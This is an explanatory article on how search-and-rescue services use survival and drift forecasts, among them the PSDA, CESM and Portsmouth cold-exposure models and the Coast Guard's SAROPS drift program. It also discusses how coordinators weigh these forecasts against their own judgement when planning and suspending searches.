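# Relying on AI survival forecasts in rescue decisions

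## What does it mean to plan a rescue around a survival forecast?

A *survival forecast* is an estimate of the chance that a missing person is still alive at a given time. Rescue services combine these estimates with maps of where the person is likely to be to decide where to search first and how long to keep searching. The models use the weather, the air or water temperature, and relatives' descriptions of the person's build, clothing and plans. Most models in operational use are based on physics, physiology or statistics from past cases. Machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data, is used in rescue work mainly in software that spots people in photographs.

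### An invented case

This case and its numbers are invented. A man of 58 goes for a hill walk alone in January and is not back by dark. His wife calls the police at seven. It is four degrees below freezing with a strong wind, and the helicopter cannot fly before morning. The *search coordinator*, the officer who plans a search and recommends or decides when to end it (services use different titles), has fourteen volunteers. Software at the control post combines the weather, the terrain and the man's description, and marks on the map a gully north of the ridge where it estimates he will collapse at one in the morning.

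The mark contains two estimates. The first is *probability of area*, the chance that the missing person is in a given part of the map, which here is 45 percent for the gully and 30 percent for the forest below it. The second is the hour, which comes from a model of the man's body. *Functional time* is how long the model predicts he will be able to move, signal or help himself, and the *forecast collapse* is the end of that time. *Survival time* is how long the model predicts he will live, including any time after the collapse.

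Where the first team goes depends on place and hour together. A rough score for each area multiplies its probability of area by the *probability of detection* (the chance that a search of an area finds the person if the person is there) and by the chance that he is alive when the team arrives. The team can reach the forest by eleven:

0.30 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.135

It can reach the gully by half past one:

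0.45 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.189

So the gully comes first. But if the survival forecast for half past one were 45 percent instead of 70, the gully would score 0.12 and the team would go to the forest, even though the man's likely position had not changed. Planners at sea have used much the same calculation. The workshop minutes in *Recommendations for the U.S. Coast Guard Survival Prediction Tool* (Turner, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2009) describe multiplying the chance of finding a person within a given time by the chance that the person is still alive.

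The forecast also affects what the team carries. If the man will have collapsed before anyone reaches him, the team needs a stretcher, insulation and someone who can treat severe hypothermia, which slows it down. If he will still be walking, a light team does better. A sweep of the same ground is also less likely to find him after he collapses, because he can no longer shout or flash a torch.

Meanwhile the forest goes unsearched, perhaps until morning, and if he is there, he waits longer for help. Suppose the software then gives him a 10 percent chance of being alive at noon and 2 percent at the next dusk. The coordinator will have those figures when considering *search suspension*, which means ending active searching while leaving the case open to new information.

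### Forecast, recommendation and decision

"Forty-five percent for the gully" is a forecast, not an instruction. Such forecasts can be judged by their *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model is well calibrated, about 45 of every hundred areas it puts at 45 percent should turn out to hold the missing person.

To turn the forecast into a recommendation such as "Send the first team to the gully," somebody has to supply a list of the available teams and choose an aim. The choice of aim matters because the plan that gives the best chance of finding the man alive by dawn can differ from the one that gives the best chance of finding him at all.

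A decision also depends on things that neither of these includes. The gully may be prone to avalanches, a second call may come in from a road accident, or the man's wife may insist that he always comes down through the forest. What she says is evidence that should change the forecast, but it is also a claim on the service, which may justify searching the forest even if the odds are poor.

A forecast, a recommendation and a decision are easy to confuse when one screen shows all three. Art Allen, an oceanographer with the U.S. Coast Guard, described a live example in Scientific American's *How Are People Lost at Sea Found?*, an interview from the 2009 search for three boaters off Florida. For each scenario, the Coast Guard's planning program, SAROPS, uses wind and current data to simulate the drift of about 10,000 objects, and their spread is the forecast. The program then recommends a set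 of search patterns for the available aircraft and boats. The controller makes the final decision. A recommended pattern may have a small lifeboat running back and forth with waves hitting its side, and the controller can redraw it on the screen and see how the change affects the probability of detection.

That search ended with the three men still missing. The captain in charge said publicly that his crews would have found any survivors on the surface, which is a claim about the crews' ability to detect them. Allen gave two reasons: the area already covered, and that the men were by then at the edge of the survival model.

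In 2008, Turner and colleagues interviewed staff at Coast Guard command centres about what else goes into the decision to suspend a search. Coordinators considered exhausted crews, dangerous weather, gaps in the area covered, and what the next of kin said about the person's fitness and will to live. They also considered wreckage. If lifejackets had been on board and none turned up among the debris, the victims might still be afloat in them. Press and political attention also counted heavily. The staff wanted a better survival model, but said it should support their decision and not dominate it. That is a fair description of a *decision aid*, software that informs or advises a person who still makes the decision.

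The coordinator also has a duty to keep asking questions, and a forecast can't do this for them. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a manual on the mathematics of searching, tells coordinators to investigate vigorously from the first alert until the rescue, because a clue can sharply reduce the uncertainty about where people are. In the Florida case, the crews found one survivor clinging to the capsized boat, and his account helped cut the search area from about 16,000 square miles to 4,700.

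Recent American policy puts more weight on the coordinator's judgement. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 037/26* (2026), a service-wide message from February, announced an interim manual under which commanders and their coordinators make key decisions from "the totality of the circumstances". Shapiro (2026), in *Coast Guard begins modernizing search and rescue policy*, calls the change the most significant overhaul in over three decades, with a further edition due later in the year. The message also lists coordinators separately from the officials who may suspend a search, so the person who plans a search is not always the one who ends it.

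### How a forecast can settle the choice

*Delegation* means letting a system's output settle a choice, by rule or by habit. It can come about without anyone having chosen it.

A written rule is the most visible way for a forecast to start determining when searches end. Suppose the service in the invented case writes in its manual that a search ends when the survival forecast falls below 5 percent. The forecast then determines when searches end, even if the person who drafted the rule only wanted districts to behave alike. The Coast Guard rules that Turner and colleagues describe did not go this far. They required coordinators to run the Cold Exposure Survival Model (CESM), a heat-loss model, for people in the water, but left the decision to suspend a search to the coordinator's judgement. The Coast Guard did have a stricter rule for another decision, though it involved no software. Until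 February 2026, the form in which a call for help arrived could by itself determine the emergency phase, the official grade of a case's urgency. Under the new policy, staff are to evaluate each case instead.

Software defaults are harder to notice. A model of death from cold needs a body temperature at which it counts a person as dead, but a coordinator sees the predicted hours and not this threshold. CESM used 28 °C. Turner's team recommended 25 °C for its successor, which lengthens the predicted survival times. Physiologists at a 2008 workshop worried that the times would become unreasonably long in warm water, and the workshop did not settle the question. CESM also gave a single figure where users wanted a range, and it could not predict survival beyond 36 hours, which made it useless to command centres in warm regions.

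Habit also affects how long searches last. Command centre staff told Turner's team that they kept searching until 150 or 200 percent of the predicted survival time had passed, and customarily added another period of daylight. In warm districts, where the model gave no usable figure, coordinators tended to follow the custom of local fire and police departments. One typical practice was to search for three days.

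Staff said they lacked confidence in the model, and the margins seem to reflect that distrust. If the predictions were in fact good, the margins were a case of *under-reliance*, which is disregarding a system's output when it is right and would have improved the decision. But a coordinator who multiplies a prediction he doesn't believe still bases the length of the search on it. A prediction of ten hours leads to a search of fifteen or twenty, and a prediction of six to a search of nine or twelve.

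Habit can also lead to the opposite problem, *over-reliance*, which means following a system's output when it is wrong and one's own judgement or evidence would have been better. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated output and discount information that contradicts it. A researcher quoted in High Country News' *Using AI to plan backcountry trips Is getting people into big trouble* (2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender", although that article is about hikers who used chatbots.

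Turner and colleagues would count the new tool as a success if coordinators stopped adding their own margins. This is sensible, because a margin on top of a margin has no clear meaning. But the coordinators' margins also absorbed the model's errors. Without them, the search ends closer to the predicted hour of death, and it becomes harder to meet the demand that the tool should not dominate decisions.

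### Stopping too early and searching too long

A coordinator can make two errors: stopping the search while the person is alive, or continuing after the person has died. If the search stops too early, someone who could have been rescued may die. That error may never be discovered, because no one is still searching and a body found months later may not show how long the person lived. A survival forecast that ends a search can therefore be a *self-fulfilling forecast*, one that causes the outcome by which it is later judged correct.

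Searching too long puts crews at risk for someone they can no longer help, and makes them unavailable for other rescues. Soundings' *The Coast Guard is constantly refining its crucial drift calculations* describes deciding when to shift resources from people who are probably dead to others who may still be alive as part of the hard choice controllers face. A family may still badly want the body found, but recovering a body may not justify the same danger as saving a life.

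In most individual cases, losing a savable life is the worse mistake, so coordinators accept long odds. According to Turner and colleagues, the next sortie's chance of success might have to fall to a few percent, or even below 1 percent, before it counted as a reason to suspend the search. Suppose that in the invented case, on the second afternoon, six more hours of searching have a 2 percent chance of finding the walker alive, and each of the fourteen volunteers has a one in 5,000 risk of being killed. The expected gain is 0.02 lives and the expected loss about 0.003, so the search continues. Coordinators then learn of an injured skier, and moving the team would raise her chance of survival by five percentage points. Continuing the search is now the worse choice, even though the walker's forecast hasn't changed.

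There is little direct evidence on how often either error happens. In interviews, the command centre staff acknowledged that the extra days they searched under press or political pressure had not succeeded. This is testimony, not a count of cases, and it concerns searches that were already long, so it can't show how many people were alive when an ordinary search stopped.

### What is in service in 2026 and what is research

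Drift models and survival models are established tools at sea. SAROPS, which the Coast Guard introduced around 2007, combines the physics of wind and current with many random trials. The survival models that Allen described compare the body's heat loss with the heat it makes by shivering. Neither SAROPS nor these survival models rely on machine learning.

The AI that rescuers already use in the field is image recognition, which does not forecast survival. Rzeczpospolita's *Zagadka czerwonej kropki na zdjęciu z drona* (2026) recounts the search for Nicola Ivaldo, a 66-year-old surgeon who disappeared in the Cottian Alps in September 2024. More than fifty rescuers searched for nearly a week without finding him. The search for his body began in July 2025, when two drones took 2,600 photographs in five hours and software picked out a red dot that proved to be his helmet. The software also flagged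 litter and oddly coloured rocks, so the rescuers narrowed the candidates by considering which route such a skilled climber would have taken. In Poland in 2021, a similar program, SARUAV, located a man with Alzheimer's disease in drone photographs after he had spent more than 24 hours outdoors, and he survived.

Software closer to the invented case is still research. In *Predictive Probability Density Mapping for Search and Rescue Using An Agent-Based Approach*, Ewers, Anderson and Thomson (2024) simulate how lost people with different psychological profiles find their own way across real terrain, then use data on how long lost people keep moving to turn the paths into a location map. In an earlier paper, *GIS Data Driven Probability Map Generation for Search and Rescue Using Agents*, they aimed to predict a missing person's "final resting location". The University of Glasgow's *Computer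 model that ‘thinks’ like a missing person could help search* reports that the team tested the simulation on a digital copy of the Isle of Arran, and that the resulting map correlated strongly with where the underlying data suggested lost people would be. The test compared the map with past records and did not involve a live search.

Other projects connect the map to drones. *Multi-UAV Search and Rescue in Wilderness Using Smart Agent-Based Probability Models* (2024) guides several drones at once using a simulated person who may wander at random, follow a trail or stay put. Ewers's doctoral thesis, *Optimising wilderness missing person search through the application of machine learning* (2026), adds a flight planner trained by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning that works by trial and reward. The thesis leaves a fully autonomous version to future work. These systems produce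 a map or a flight path. To also predict the hour at which the missing person would collapse, a developer would have to combine them with a model of how the body cools.

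## How does a model estimate how long a person can function and survive?

A survival model uses a description of a person and the conditions around them to calculate how quickly the body will cool or dehydrate. The U.S. Coast Guard's program for this is the Probability of Survival Decision Aid (PSDA), which the U.S. Army Research Institute of Environmental Medicine built from physics and physiology. The boating magazine Soundings reports in an undated article that the Coast Guard uses PSDA. In 2009, command centres were still using CESM, the Canadian heat-loss model. The University of Portsmouth in England instead estimated survival from records of past accidents. None of the three models uses machine learning.

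PSDA estimates how long a person could survive before dying of cold or dehydration. In *Probability of Survival Decision Aid (PSDA)*, Xu, Amin and Santee (2008) leave out cold shock (the gasping and strain on the heart in the first minutes of immersion), swimming failure, injury and starvation, because nobody on shore can tell whether these have happened. The program assumes that the person has survived all of them. According to Soundings, the program also assumes that the person is afloat, even without a life jacket, although drowning is the most likely cause of death.

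### What the coordinator enters

The program's ten inputs cover air and water temperature, humidity, wind, clothing, how much of the body is under water and in what kind of sea, and the person's sex, height, weight and body fat. It uses these to calculate about 60 values for the different parts of the body.

Relatives rarely know a body fat percentage, so the program estimates it from the body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. For men the formula is:

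body fat (%) = 3.76 × BMI − 0.04 × BMI² − 47.80

An average American man, 1.76 m tall and weighing 86 kg, has a BMI of 27.8, which the formula converts to about 26 percent body fat. If his wife says he is very lean, the coordinator can choose that description from a menu, and the program subtracts twice the formula's standard error, or about nine percentage points.

The program accepts only heights from 1.60 to 1.92 m for men and from 1.48 to 1.76 m for women. Its height and weight limits include more than 90 percent of American adults but no young children, so a coordinator searching for an eight-year-old could only enter the measurements of a small adult.

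Clothing insulation is measured in clo. One clo is a thermal resistance of 0.155 square metres × °C per watt, so a higher number means less heat escapes. Most ordinary clothing loses almost all its insulation in water. An autumn outfit has 0.97 clo when dry and 0.05 when submerged in a calm sea. A wetsuit has 0.50 in the same water, and the warmest dry suit on the program's list has 1.01.

Waves cut the insulation of clothing to 60 percent of its calm-water value and nearly triple the rate at which water carries heat away from the body's surface. If the coordinator has no information about sea conditions, the program assumes the person is immersed to the neck in rough water. This default shortens the forecast, while the assumption that the person is afloat lengthens it.

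### Heat balance and water balance

PSDA represents the body as six cylinders: head, torso, arms, hands, legs and feet. Each has a core surrounded by muscle, fat and skin, with clothing as an optional outer layer. Blood is a separate pool, so the body has 6 × 4 + 1 = 25 compartments. Their sizes depend on the person's height, weight and body fat.

The program then moves forward through time and updates the temperature of each compartment. In outline, the rule is:

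temperature change = (heat produced + heat brought by blood − heat lost) ÷ heat capacity

Heat capacity is the heat needed to warm the compartment by one degree. Heat passes outward through the layers and escapes through the skin, and some leaves with the breath. If the inside of a wetsuit is 20 degrees warmer than the outside, the suit lets through 20 ÷ (0.50 × 0.155), or about 258 watts per square metre. The warmest dry suit would let through about 128. In rough water, the wetsuit would let through about 430.

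Shivering replaces some of this heat. The program combines the temperatures of core, muscle and skin into one signal, and when the signal falls below a threshold, the simulated blood vessels narrow and shivering begins. Shivering has a maximum strength, and it weakens over time and as the core gets colder. At the 2008 workshop whose minutes Turner and colleagues include, Peter Tikuisis, who developed CESM, said the usual assumption is that shivering declines gradually below 32 °C and stops at 30 °C. Once it stops, the body replaces much less of the heat it loses.

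Body fat insulates the body but goes with weaker shivering, so Xu and colleagues tell users to try several body fat values. Their example is the average man up to his neck in rough water at 7 °C. In a swimsuit, his predicted survival time is 5.3 hours if he is very lean, 7.5 hours with medium fat and 8.5 hours if he is very fat. With medium fat and the warmest dry suit, it is 25.1 hours. In this example, the forecast depends more on what his family says he was wearing than on his build.

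For dehydration, PSDA adds up sweat, moisture in the breath and half a litre of urine a day. It also has a second method for people in boats and rafts, which comes from a 1940s study of eight enlisted men and a few volunteers who sat in life rafts off Florida:

daily loss (% of body weight) = 1.86 + 0.008 × exp(0.177 × air temperature in °C)

Here exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. At 30 °C the formula gives a loss of about 3.5 percent of body weight a day, so the person would reach 20 percent, the level the program treats as fatal, in just under six days. At 20 °C it would take more than nine days. Xu and colleagues had no long-term records to show which of the two methods is more accurate, so they advise asking experienced staff when the methods disagree.

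### From core temperature to hours

The program estimates functional time and survival time from its predicted curve of falling core temperature. Functional time ends when the predicted temperature reaches 34 °C, about three degrees below normal, and survival time ends when it reaches 30 °C. In the 2008 version, the forecast stops at 80 hours for people in water and 240 hours for people in air, whether or not the predicted temperature has reached either threshold. By 2009, the limit for water was 120 hours.

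The functional threshold is the less certain of the two. A core temperature of 34 °C marks the point where a person can no longer do useful physical work in PSDA, but the point where they can no longer think clearly enough to save themselves in CESM. Physiologists at the workshop pointed out that incapacity depends more on the temperature of muscles and nerves than on core temperature. The forecast could therefore show hours of functional time left for a person whose hands are already too cold to work a flare.

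Each predicted time is a single number, but actual times vary from person to person. To estimate this variation, Xu and colleagues ran PSDA on 100 computer-generated people with a realistic mix of heights and weights. PSDA predicted that half of them would still be alive after 2.8 hours in water at 0 °C, 5.0 hours at 5 °C, 7.4 hours at 10 °C and 12.6 hours at 15 °C. At 0 °C, predicted survival times ranged from 1.2 to 3.8 hours.

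These percentages reflect only differences in body build. They leave out the chance of drowning and uncertainty about the fatal temperature, so "50 percent alive" is not a calibrated probability. PSDA can also calculate a probability for one individual, using a method by the engineer Eugene Wissler. Its formula reproduces a survival curve drawn from wartime sea rescues. There was no such curve for people in air or for dehydration, and Xu and colleagues say users should treat the probabilities as theoretical.

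### The Canadian and Portsmouth models

CESM represents the body more simply than PSDA does, as a single cylinder divided at the waterline into a wet part and a dry part. Its developers adjusted it to match known survival cases. It covers only cold and uses a fatal temperature of 28 °C, which specialists agreed on at a British workshop in the 1990s.

The Portsmouth model has no body and no core temperature. Its developers analysed 1,593 accidental immersions in the United Kingdom between 1992 and 2006, and fitted curves from the Weibull family, which engineers use to describe how long machine parts last. The general form is:

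chance of surviving to time t = exp(−(t ÷ a)^k)

The number *a* sets the time scale, and *k* sets how the risk changes over time. The risk per hour falls from the start if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and grows if *k* is above 1. The developers found five factors associated with survival: water temperature, the type of water (coastal or offshore, for example), age, clothing and whether the person had a flotation device.

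This model can account for some of the deaths that PSDA leaves out. Turner and colleagues give its equation for the early period, with t in hours and T as the water temperature in °C:

chance of survival = exp(−0.349 × t × exp(−0.094 × T))

After one hour in water at 10 °C, the estimated probability of survival is 0.87, so about 13 people in a hundred have died, long before PSDA would predict any deaths from cold. At 5 °C, the probability is 0.80. Turner's team proposed multiplying the two models' survival probabilities in water below 15 °C. In the 10 °C simulation, this would lower the share of people alive after 7.4 hours from 50 to about 44 percent.

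The Portsmouth model is of little use for periods longer than a day. Its developers tried to extend it with warm-water cases from American records, but most of the records included only the time in the water, the temperature and the outcome. They limited the model to water below 14 °C and periods under 14 hours.

The two approaches also differ on age. Age was linked to survival in the British records, but Turner's team rejected it as an input for the new tool because the Army's model could estimate the thickness of the fat layer without it. That reason is weak because age could affect survival in other ways, such as through the heart. Soundings, however, lists age and fitness among the facts that the Coast Guard's program now takes into account.

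### Which core temperature counts as death?

The three proposed thresholds were 30 °C in PSDA as the Army delivered it, 28 °C in CESM, and the 25 °C that Turner's team recommended. Medical evidence doesn't clearly support any one of them. Fatal core temperatures in published reports range from 15.7 to 32 °C, and one person recovered after cooling to 13.7 °C.

The disagreement is partly about what kills a person at sea. The literature review that Turner and colleagues relied on concluded that a person kept safely afloat will very probably die at a core body temperature of 25 °C, and certainly at 21 °C, because the heart and breathing fail. Without flotation, they would probably drown at about 27 °C. Physiologists who preferred 28 or 30 °C argued that a barely conscious person can't keep waves out of their mouth and so may drown before their heart fails. Turner's team chose the lower number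 as a safety margin.

They also ran PSDA with thresholds of 25 and 28 °C for men and women of medium build, both naked and in a heavy marine suit. Lowering the threshold from 28 to 25 °C added between 3.5 and more than 14 hours to the predicted survival time, with larger increases for women and for people in the suit. These are large changes, given that half the simulated people in water at 10 °C were dead after 7.4 hours. Lowering the threshold from the original 30 °C to 25 °C would add even more time.

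In warmer water, a simulated body may never cool to the threshold, and the forecast then runs to the program's time limit. In the same test, the bodies stopped cooling at a water temperature somewhere between 15 and 20 °C, depending on sex and insulation, because they were producing as much heat as they lost.

It is unclear whether the Coast Guard adopted 25 °C. Turner's team said in 2009 that the service should re-examine the figure. Soundings gives no fatal temperature for the current program, and the U.S. Coast Guard's February 2026 message about its interim search manual does not mention survival models. Anyone comparing a current forecast with the ones quoted here would first need to know the fatal temperature the program uses.

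### Checking the forecasts against real cases

Researchers can check only the first part of the cooling curve in the laboratory, because they have to stop before volunteers are in danger. In one experiment, ten people walked on treadmills in water at 10 and 15 °C for about two hours. In another, up to ten people sat in water at 8 °C for as long as six hours. PSDA's predicted core temperatures fell within the normal spread of the measurements in both experiments, but no volunteer's core temperature came near 30 °C.

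For longer exposures, Xu and colleagues used data from accidents. The table shows the accidents in which the person was not swimming and the researchers knew their height and weight.

| Case | Water | What happened | Predicted survival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaymas, Mexico: man in a wetsuit | 17 °C | Rescued after 38 hours | 41.2 hours |
| Guaymas: four people in pyjamas | 17 °C | Died after 9, 11, 12 and 14 hours | 11.4, 13.0, 17.0 and 13.1 hours |
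| Chamberlain Lake, Maine: two people in life jackets | 10 °C | Died after 1 hour and after 1 to 2 hours | 5.0 and 4.2 hours |
| Chamberlain Lake: third person in a life jacket | 10 °C | Rescued after about 2 hours, nearly unconscious | 12.4 hours |
| Northern California: crewman without a survival suit | 14.4 °C | Rescued after 9.7 hours | 19 hours |
| New Zealand: Rob Hewitt, diver in a wetsuit | 16 °C | Rescued after 75 hours | 81.3 hours |

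Xu and colleagues conclude that the predictions were either very close to the real survival times or longer. The deaths are the most informative cases, because no one knows how much longer the survivors could have lasted. At Guaymas the errors were between one and five hours. In Maine the predicted survival time was five times the real one for one person and at least twice the real one for the other.

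Xu and colleagues call such long predictions conservative because they keep a search going. This is reasonable when a coordinator is deciding whether to stop. But coordinators can also use the same forecast to decide where to send a team first, and an overestimate can do harm in that decision. A coordinator who believed that the two people in Maine had four or five hours might have sent the only boat to someone else.

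The California crewman's case is clearer evidence of error in the cooling curve itself. The model estimated his core temperature at 35.6 °C when he was rescued, but at the hospital it was 30.0 °C. The core can keep cooling after a person leaves the water, as blood returns from cold skin and limbs, but Xu and colleagues don't think this explains the whole gap. He was also still alive at 30.0 °C, the core temperature at which their program counts a person as dead.

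Swimmers are harder to predict, because the program assumes that a person in the water is resting and warms up only by shivering. Xu and colleagues compared its predictions with data from nine people who swam the English Channel in the 1950s. One swimmer left the water after 23.5 hours with a core temperature of 37.8 °C. The model predicted 28.7 °C, which is below its own threshold for death. A statistical test found that the group's predicted and measured temperatures did not differ significantly, but with only nine swimmers and errors in both directions, it could easily have missed a real difference. A group result also doesn't rule out large errors for individuals, such as the nine-degree error for the swimmer above.

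Rob Hewitt's case looks like the model's best result. He was an experienced diver, 1.75 m tall and 105 kg, and wore a full wetsuit with gloves and a hood. PSDA predicted that he could function for 72.3 hours and survive for 81.3 hours. He reported being delirious and disoriented towards the end of his third day in the water, which fits the predicted core temperature of 32.5 °C at the time of rescue. But this check relies on his symptoms, since there was no measured temperature to compare with the prediction.

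Turner and colleagues note the same kind of gap throughout the accident data, where nobody knows how much longer each survivor would have lasted or the core temperature at which the others died. Turner and colleagues still judged PSDA the best model of its type and recommended it. Its developers described it as "to a degree, untested" and said it should not be the main basis for a search decision.

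### A search-time ceiling from twelve survivors

Because PSDA may predict no death from cold in warm water, Turner's team wanted an outer limit based on what people had actually survived. They proposed this formula:

longest expected survival (hours) = 5.75 × exp(0.1 × sea temperature in °C)

The model gives a limit of 9.5 hours at 5 °C, 15.6 hours at 10 °C and 70 hours at 25 °C. The limit roughly doubles with every seven-degree rise. The model does not account for clothing, build or age.

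At 16 °C, the temperature of the water Hewitt was in, the calculation is:

5.75 × exp(1.6) = 5.75 × 4.95 ≈ 28.5 hours

He survived for 75 hours, more than two and a half times as long. The formula does not reach 75 hours until the water is almost 26 °C.

His case was part of the data behind the formula. Turner and colleagues started with British and American immersion records and cases from published literature. They excluded the survivors of the USS *Indianapolis*, a warship sunk in the Second World War, because the records were poor. That left 501 cases of people who survived. From these they picked the 13 that marked the longest survival times across the range of sea temperatures. They dropped one of the 13, in which two boys had drifted for six days off the Carolinas, because the boys had not been immersed.

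For the remaining twelve, the team plotted the logarithm of survival time against water temperature and fitted a straight line, which becomes an exponential curve when converted back to hours. They then raised the curve to the upper edge of a 95 percent confidence interval, to allow for variation and because each survivor could have lasted longer. Hewitt's case was so far from the others that it widened the interval and raised the curve, but his survival time was still above it.

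The team reported that the curve covers every known case except his. The man in the wetsuit at Guaymas appears to be another exception. The formula gives 31.5 hours at 17 °C, but rescuers found him alive after 38. He had been clinging to a wooden door, so he may have been partly out of the water some of the time, but Xu and colleagues count the full 38 hours as survival in the water.

Both men were wearing wetsuits. The formula's main weakness is that it gives the same limit to a person in a wetsuit and a person in a T-shirt. For the man at Guaymas, PSDA predicted 22.3 hours without the wetsuit and 41.2 with it. Another weakness is that the curve is fitted to a dozen record cases spanning 26 degrees of sea temperature. At any one temperature, the limit depends on one or two people, and the other 489 survivors had no effect on the curve. A confidence interval around such a curve describes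 the scatter of past records, so it can't show that nobody will survive longer.

Turner's team recommended showing the ceiling as a line on the coordinator's screen, with a note that it was not an instruction to suspend the search. Soundings lists functional time, survival time from cold and survival time from dehydration as the three outputs of the program in service, but does not list a ceiling.

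### What changes on land

PSDA has a setting for people in air, which its developers, Xu and colleagues, intended for boats and rafts. They also tested it on one case on land, a woman near Seattle who was trapped in her crashed car for seven or eight days in September 2007. The air averaged about 13 °C, and she was found alive with kidney failure. Xu and colleagues didn't know her height, weight or clothing, so they used the measurements of an average American woman. With spring or autumn clothes, the model predicted that she would die of cold after 107 hours (about four and a half days). With winter clothes, it predicted that dehydration would limit her survival to 192 hours (eight days).

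The second figure matches what happened, but only because Xu and colleagues could choose between two sets of clothing after they knew the outcome. During the search, the forecast would have ranged from four and a half to eight days. The case is better evidence of how strongly clothing affects the forecast than of the model's accuracy.

The walker in the invented case produces heat while he walks and much less once he sits down exhausted, but PSDA assumes he is at rest the whole time. Its clothing values for people in air assume dry clothes, so it would overestimate his survival time in rain or wet snow. If an avalanche buried him, he could suffocate long before his core cooled to 30 °C, and none of the three models calculates how long his air would last.

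A simpler way to estimate survival in land searches is to count how past searches ended. Xu and colleagues cite a study of searches in Oregon, on land, in mountains and on lakes, which found that the chance of finding people alive was high during the first 17 hours, moderate up to about 50 hours and low after 51. These figures include deaths from falls, injuries and all other causes that a heat-balance model leaves out, but they don't account for a particular person's clothing or the temperature that night.

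### The shortage of records

Better survival models, including machine-learned ones, would require better records of the people rescuers find. Turner and colleagues learned that Coast Guard rescue swimmers sometimes recorded a survivor's vital signs on a medical form, but the forms stayed on paper at air stations, and the team could not obtain even a sample. They recommended that crews record each person's height, weight, clothing, time in the water and body temperature whenever doing so would not interfere with care.

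The sinking of the fishing vessel *Alaska Ranger* had already given one example of what this could provide. The crew of the Coast Guard cutter *Munro* measured the core temperatures of 20 survivors and one person who had died. A researcher from the U.S. National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health was also interviewing the survivors, and could have recorded their heights and weights and how well their survival suits had worked.

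## How does a model estimate where a person will be found?

A location model divides a map into areas and estimates the probability that the person is in each one, called the probability of area. On land, coordinators can use statistics from past searches. At sea, the U.S. Coast Guard simulates how wind and current carry a person. Researchers at the University of Glasgow simulate the decisions of lost walkers, using hand-written rules rather than machine learning.

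### Statistics from past searches

There are far more records of where lost people were found than of their body temperature. Robert Koester, an American search researcher, gathered more than 50,000 cases into the International Search & Rescue Incident Database. Adventure Journal's *The Burgeoning Science of Search and Rescue* recounts that he began in 1989 by averaging the records of two dozen lost people with dementia. His 2008 book, *Lost Person Behavior*, sorts lost people into 41 categories, such as hikers, hunters and mountain bikers. For each category, it lists how far people travelled from where they were last seen, how much height they gained or lost, and how long they kept moving. Hunters tend to end up about 100 feet downhill. Cross-country skiers, who often keep moving to stay warm, go more than twice as far as hunters.

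The book gives the distances in quartiles, which a coordinator can draw as rings on a map. Suppose a quarter of solo hikers are found within 1 km of the last-seen point, half within 3 km and three quarters within 6 km (these distances are invented). The inner circle covers about 3 square kilometres and has a 25 percent chance of containing the hiker, or about 8 percent per square kilometre. The next ring has the same chance spread over 25 square kilometres, or about 1 percent per square kilometre. In the third ring, the chance falls to 0.3 percent per square kilometre. A team should therefore start near the last-seen point, even though three quarters of hikers are found more than 1 km away.

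The estimate depends heavily on which category the missing person is placed in. Ewers and colleagues point out that the radius containing 95 percent of lost children aged 12 to 15 is 5.65 times the radius for those aged 10 to 12. Area grows with the square of the radius, so the older group's search area is about 32 times as large, and a coordinator looking for a twelve-year-old could use either category.

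Rings also don't account for terrain. Matt Jacobs, a software developer and volunteer searcher in California, used Koester's database to study the terrain within about 2 km of where hikers, hunters and gatherers were found. Between 60 and 80 percent of these people were close to a feature such as a ridge, road, trail or stream. Injured people were 12 times as likely to be near a place where a stream and trail meet as at a random spot in the same circle. Jacobs suggests that teams check such features before sweeping whole areas.

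Matthew Read, a 19-year-old who got lost in Glacier National Park in May 2023, behaved much as the hiker statistics predict. He slid down a snow slope, followed the path water would take, and waited near a stream about three miles from the trailhead. But the helicopter crew who spotted his tracks were demonstrating an infrared camera and were not part of the official search, so his case doesn't show that the statistics led anyone to him.

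Few independent researchers have tested the statistics. Koester estimated that using them cuts search times by about half, in a study that was unpublished when Adventure Journal reported it. A 2014 study of Yosemite National Park suggested that averages from around the world may fit poorly in a landscape of cliffs and canyons. An earlier thesis on Yosemite proposed counting watersheds, areas of land that drain into the same stream. According to Ewers and colleagues, it found that 48 percent of lost people were in the watershed where they started and 38 percent were in a neighbouring one. In a later comparison that Koester co-authored, his model did better than the watershed model, and a combination of the two did better than either. All these figures describe people whom searchers found, and those still missing may have gone elsewhere.

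Several groups have built more detailed models on the same data, but Krystal Dacey, a geospatial researcher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, and her colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used a spatial model other than the rings in a live search. Dacey told Adventure Journal that Australian teams already find most lost people with their existing methods, so they have little reason to try new software during an emergency.

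### Drift at sea

Wind and current carry a person adrift, so forecasts of their location start from physics. The Coast Guard's first method, from around 1957, was simple enough to work out by hand. In *Review of Search Theory*, Frost and Stone (2001) complained that the service used more sophisticated techniques to predict the path of oil spills than to search for people. They recommended a new program that would simulate many possible drifts. In *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System*, Kratzke, Stone and Frost (2010) explain step by step how the program that followed, SAROPS, works.

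The coordinator starts with one or more scenarios for what may have happened and gives each one a weight. In one scenario, a boat loses power at a known position. In another, it gets into trouble somewhere along a planned voyage, and the coordinator can mark a stretch of water as up to ten times as dangerous as the rest. For each scenario, the program creates between 2,500 and 10,000 particles. A particle is one possible history of the missing person, with a route, a time when things went wrong and a drift path afterwards. It also has a type, such as a person in the water or a life raft.

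The current carries a particle at the current's own speed. Wind is harder to model, because it pushes only on the part above the water and often at an angle. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, who used a modified version of SAROPS, give this average for a dead body afloat:

downwind drift (cm per second) = 1.17 × wind speed (metres per second) + 10.2

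In a wind of 10 metres per second, the body drifts at about 22 cm per second, or 19 km a day, on top of any movement with the current. It also drifts sideways, and since nobody can predict whether it will go left or right, the program switches between the two at random times. The program also varies the wind and current slightly for each particle. The particles gradually spread out, and each map cell's share of their total weight is its probability of area, the estimated chance that the body is in that cell.

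The planning part of SAROPS then proposes a rectangle for each aircraft or boat to search. It multiplies the probability that the person is inside the rectangle by the probability of detection, and moves and reshapes the rectangles to raise the overall chance of finding the person, alive or dead. SAROPS also estimates survival times from water temperature, but this calculation doesn't include them.

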